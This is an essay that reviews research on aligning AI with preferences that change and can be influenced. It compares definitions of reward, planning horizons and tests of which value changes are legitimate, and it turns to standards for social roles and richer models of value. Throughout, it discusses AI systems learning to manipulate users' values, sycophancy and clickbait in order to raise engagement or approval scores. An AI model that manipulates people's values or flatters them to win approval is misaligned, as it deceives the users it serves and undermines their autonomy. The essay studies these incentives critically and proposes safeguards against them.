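Under the last definition, ParetoUD, the system considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the UD in the name), meaning that every version of the person rates them at least as highly as having no system. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved on for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob's system must leave him alone, since his original values reject the alternative. But suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the present Taylor, the future cook and the future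 teacher all think that staying stuck would be worst. The system may then encourage either career.

Several of these definitions roughly describe existing systems. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. RLHF resembles final reward if each word of an answer counts as a step, since annotators judge the answer after reading it, but it resembles myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches rest on simplifications. For example, the annotator is usually not the person who will use the chatbot.

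"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Its evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that each definition can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. The examples also can't rule out a better definition.

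A second example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, supports a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has more energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. Any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues are less sure about Diana than about Bob, because she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. A designer could add information that distinguishes the cases, such as whether the content is true, but would first have to decide that truth matters.

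### Planning less far ahead

Changing Bob brings a net gain only from the third step, so a system that planned for one or two steps would leave him alone. Shorter planning helps limit influence in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system that plans for fewer can't learn to carry them out. Other kinds are possible within a short plan but bring a loss at first, and the plan ends before the gain arrives.

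Carroll and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose a person can be in only two cognitive states, one of the system's actions moves her permanently from the first to the second, and nothing happens by chance. If her long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always change her.

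Some influence brings immediate gains, however, and a system that plans only a short way ahead doesn't account for the later damage. Suppose a clickbait headline gets 3 clicks today and an honest one gets 2, but a reader who has fallen for clickbait trusts the site less and clicks only once the next day. A system that plans for one day picks the clickbait, while one that plans for two days starts with honest news, because 2 clicks followed by 3 is more than 3 followed by 1. It still uses clickbait on the second day, because its plan doesn't include the clicks lost afterward. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

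It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system optimized only one step at a time, but the watch time it predicted depended on many later steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. They add that real recommendation systems are messier than this, and that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect.

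### Evidence from trained systems

These results describe incentives, meaning what the highest-scoring policy would do. Training may not find that policy, and real people may be harder to change than Bob. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and sycophantic chatbots as evidence that the problem already exists. Both examples fit their account, as does OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Sycophancy is only indirect evidence for Bob's case. It shows that training can teach a system to win approval, but a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up without changing what the user values, just as a misleading headline can earn a click without changing the reader's interests.

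Other research shows that software can affect how people behave. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole network. A later version of the paper, also from 2026, cites studies that found changes in people's self-confidence and ways of communicating when they interacted with AI. But people can cooperate more or communicate differently without changing their values, and neither result shows that a system learned to change people because doing so raised its score.

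A direct test would randomly assign people to a system trained on their approval, a similar system trained another way, or no system. Researchers would measure everyone's values several times before and after. Carroll and colleagues' account predicts that the first group's values would change more than the others' and become easier for the system to satisfy.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Refusing to influence anyone would rule out tutors and therapists along with manipulators. A designer who wants to allow some changes and prevent others needs a test of legitimacy. The simplest tests ask the person, either before the change or after it:

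| Change | Earlier self approves | Later self approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes |
| Diana starts to exercise | No | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No |
| Taylor settles on a career | Yes | Yes |

If the earlier self decides, the system can help a person outgrow her values only if she already wants to. A man who grew up with a prejudice could veto losing it. This test also permits making Derek a poet.

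Letting the later self decide respects the person who has to live with the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce the judgement that is supposed to justify it. The altered Bob is sincerely glad that the system changed him, but the system wrongly caused that gladness too.

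Pettigrew therefore suggests that people should agree both before and after, and ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions. Only Taylor passes this test in the table. The test again treats Bob and Diana alike, and a friend who drags Diana out for a run would fail it.

Another option is to give each self a weight, as Pettigrew's theory does for people's own decisions. In Bob's case, if w is the weight on his original values, constant exposure scores 100 − 200w per step and constant inaction scores 110w − 100. Inaction scores higher only if w is above about 65%. Bob's scores don't determine whether w should be 60% or 70%. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's plans can become inconsistent if she reassesses the weights at each decision.

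According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether a person could judge her whole life from no particular point in it. He rejected this as a practical possibility because people always make their evaluations at some particular time. The earlier Bob and the later Bob can each judge the change, but neither has a timeless viewpoint that could settle their disagreement.

#### Reflection with good information

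Another test is what the person would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer of this kind in 1952, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies a similar idea to AI. This test can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because a well-informed Bob would presumably see that the theories are false, while a well-informed Diana might well be glad to have exercised.

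But nobody is ever in this ideal state, so a system can't observe what a person in it would want. It would have to predict this using a theory of which beliefs are true and which reasoning is good, and the designer would have to supply that theory. More information also doesn't always settle the question. Before he becomes a poet, Derek may know exactly how unhappy he will be and still want to do it.

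#### Absence of manipulation

One approach is to judge a change by how it came about, rather than by which values the person ends up with. On this view, a change doesn't count if a system deceived or pressured her into it, even if she now approves of it. This explains why Bob's later approval counts for so little, and it still allows for changes that come from honest teaching and argument.

But people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A true story can move someone more than it should, and a tutor who praises a student to keep her interested uses some of the same techniques as a sycophantic chatbot. Comparing a person with who she would have become without the system doesn't settle the question, because a news feed has to show her something and there may be no neutral selection to compare it with. Kanwal and Tran argue that tools, media and institutions shape what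 people want in any case, and that even asking someone for her preferences helps to form them. Changes that no system caused can also be bad, since Bob could have learned about the same theories from his neighbour.

#### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have preferences about what they want. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish he didn't, and a system could act on that wish to help him. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and not the change from one set of values to another. They suggest extending the model to score such changes.

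Such wishes are useful because a person can state them in advance. When Alice first tells her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to cancel the instruction. She might choose a day's delay, which would keep a sudden craving from cancelling it but still allow a considered change of mind.

The strongest objection is that these wishes can change too. An assistant that has soothed Alice's worries may also have convinced her that she was silly to want restrictions. If so, she approves of her new taste for burgers because she now wishes not to worry about food. The system must still decide whether to believe the earlier or the later Alice, this time about her wishes. One could ask whether she wants to have her new wish, but the assistant could have influenced that answer too.

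Kanwal and Tran combine several of these tests. They want a person's values to change coherently, with her endorsement on reflection, on the basis of good information, with protection from manipulation, and in a way that leaves her more capable. They also divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. This suggests that a system could follow a new lunch order at once but ask for better evidence before concluding that someone's basic commitments have changed. The tests can still conflict. A woman who leaves a strict religious community after long reflection may endorse the change completely although it breaks with everything she valued before, and a system that put coherence first would hold her back.

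### Standards for social roles

If no version of the person has clear authority, it may be a mistake to aim at her preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual view preferentist. On this view, preferences represent what people value, rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and an aligned system does the same on people's behalf. They object that the meaning of alignment becomes unclear once a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. In their view, a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

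They propose that each system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. A good human assistant in Alice's position might remind her of what she had asked for, check that she meant to cancel it, and then respect her answer. He would not spend months calming her fears to make his job easier.

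The proposal handles Bob's case well. If a news service's standards forbid it to promote false claims for the sake of engagement, that rule applies however much the altered Bob enjoys them. The system gains nothing by changing him, because his approval no longer decides whether it has behaved well. Diana's trainer can follow a different standard that permits some encouragement but requires it to stop when she clearly refuses.

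But any plausible standard for an assistant will require it to respect the user's wishes, so someone must still decide which wishes count. The people who negotiate the standards can also change, partly because of the systems they use. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could apply to a society whose collective preferences shift over time. A system that influenced millions of users could, in principle, alter the standards meant to restrain it. This would probably happen more slowly than Bob's conversion, leaving people time to object.

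### Richer models of value

Another proposal keeps the individual's values as the target but records more about them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a preference ordering contains no reasons. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she does so out of ambition or because of social pressure. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent what a value is for and how it connects to other values. For example, a model might record that someone looks after her health to be there for her children.

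This would help a system interpret a change. Alice gave her first instruction because of her health problems. If her doctor has since told her that she has recovered, that reason no longer applies and the assistant can drop the instruction. If she is just hungry, the reason still applies. Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. Keswani and colleagues, in their study of kidney choices, called for data about people's reasons on similar grounds.

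Edelman and colleagues also argue that corrections to preference data already depend on ideas from outside the data, such as what counts as addiction or full information. Their argument is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and supports stating normative assumptions openly, but it doesn't show that thick models contain the right assumptions.

They also argue that a list of principles in ordinary language, such as the constitutions and specifications developers give to chatbots, has too little structure to support reliable reasoning about new cases. But they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also want a model to recognise values that most people would accept as legitimate and to separate these from fads, tastes and addictions. Such a system could classify the deepest commitment of someone with unusual values as a fad.

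### The 2026 review of alignment research

The review by Smart and colleagues supports both proposals. They found that most alignment papers leave values undefined, and they argue that relying on preferences reduces complex values, which differ between cultures, to choices between two options. They checked whether each paper treated value as one thing or many, whether it assumed that values can be measured, and whether it described values in their social setting.

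Their sample probably exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences. They started from four well-known papers, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, and searched for later papers that cited them. Researchers who approach values differently had less reason to cite those four. The sample also ends in 2024. The review is better evidence about the most influential line of work than about alignment research as a whole.

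Smart and colleagues noticed that many of the papers used language models in place of human annotators, and they warn that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values in AI systems. Using models this way could also lock in old judgements. If a model trained on last year's human judgements supplies this year's labels, people can change their minds without the training data reflecting it.

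### Standards and values still need human judgements

A defender of preference learning can reply that all of these proposals still require asking people questions and interpreting their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include collecting people's normative judgements among their alternatives. Edelman and colleagues say that their project needs ways to elicit values and norms and to capture how these might change. People's answers about what a good assistant should do may be as inconsistent as their other stated preferences.

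The reply is correct, but the proposals still have two advantages. First, a question such as "Should a news service promote claims that it knows are false?" is separate from what Bob feels like watching tonight, so his answer to one needn't decide the other. Second, because a standard applies to many users, people can spend time debating, publishing and revising it, which nobody could do for each of Bob's clicks. Researchers could test whether people's judgements about standards are steadier than their preferences by putting both kinds of question to the same people several times, at short and long intervals.
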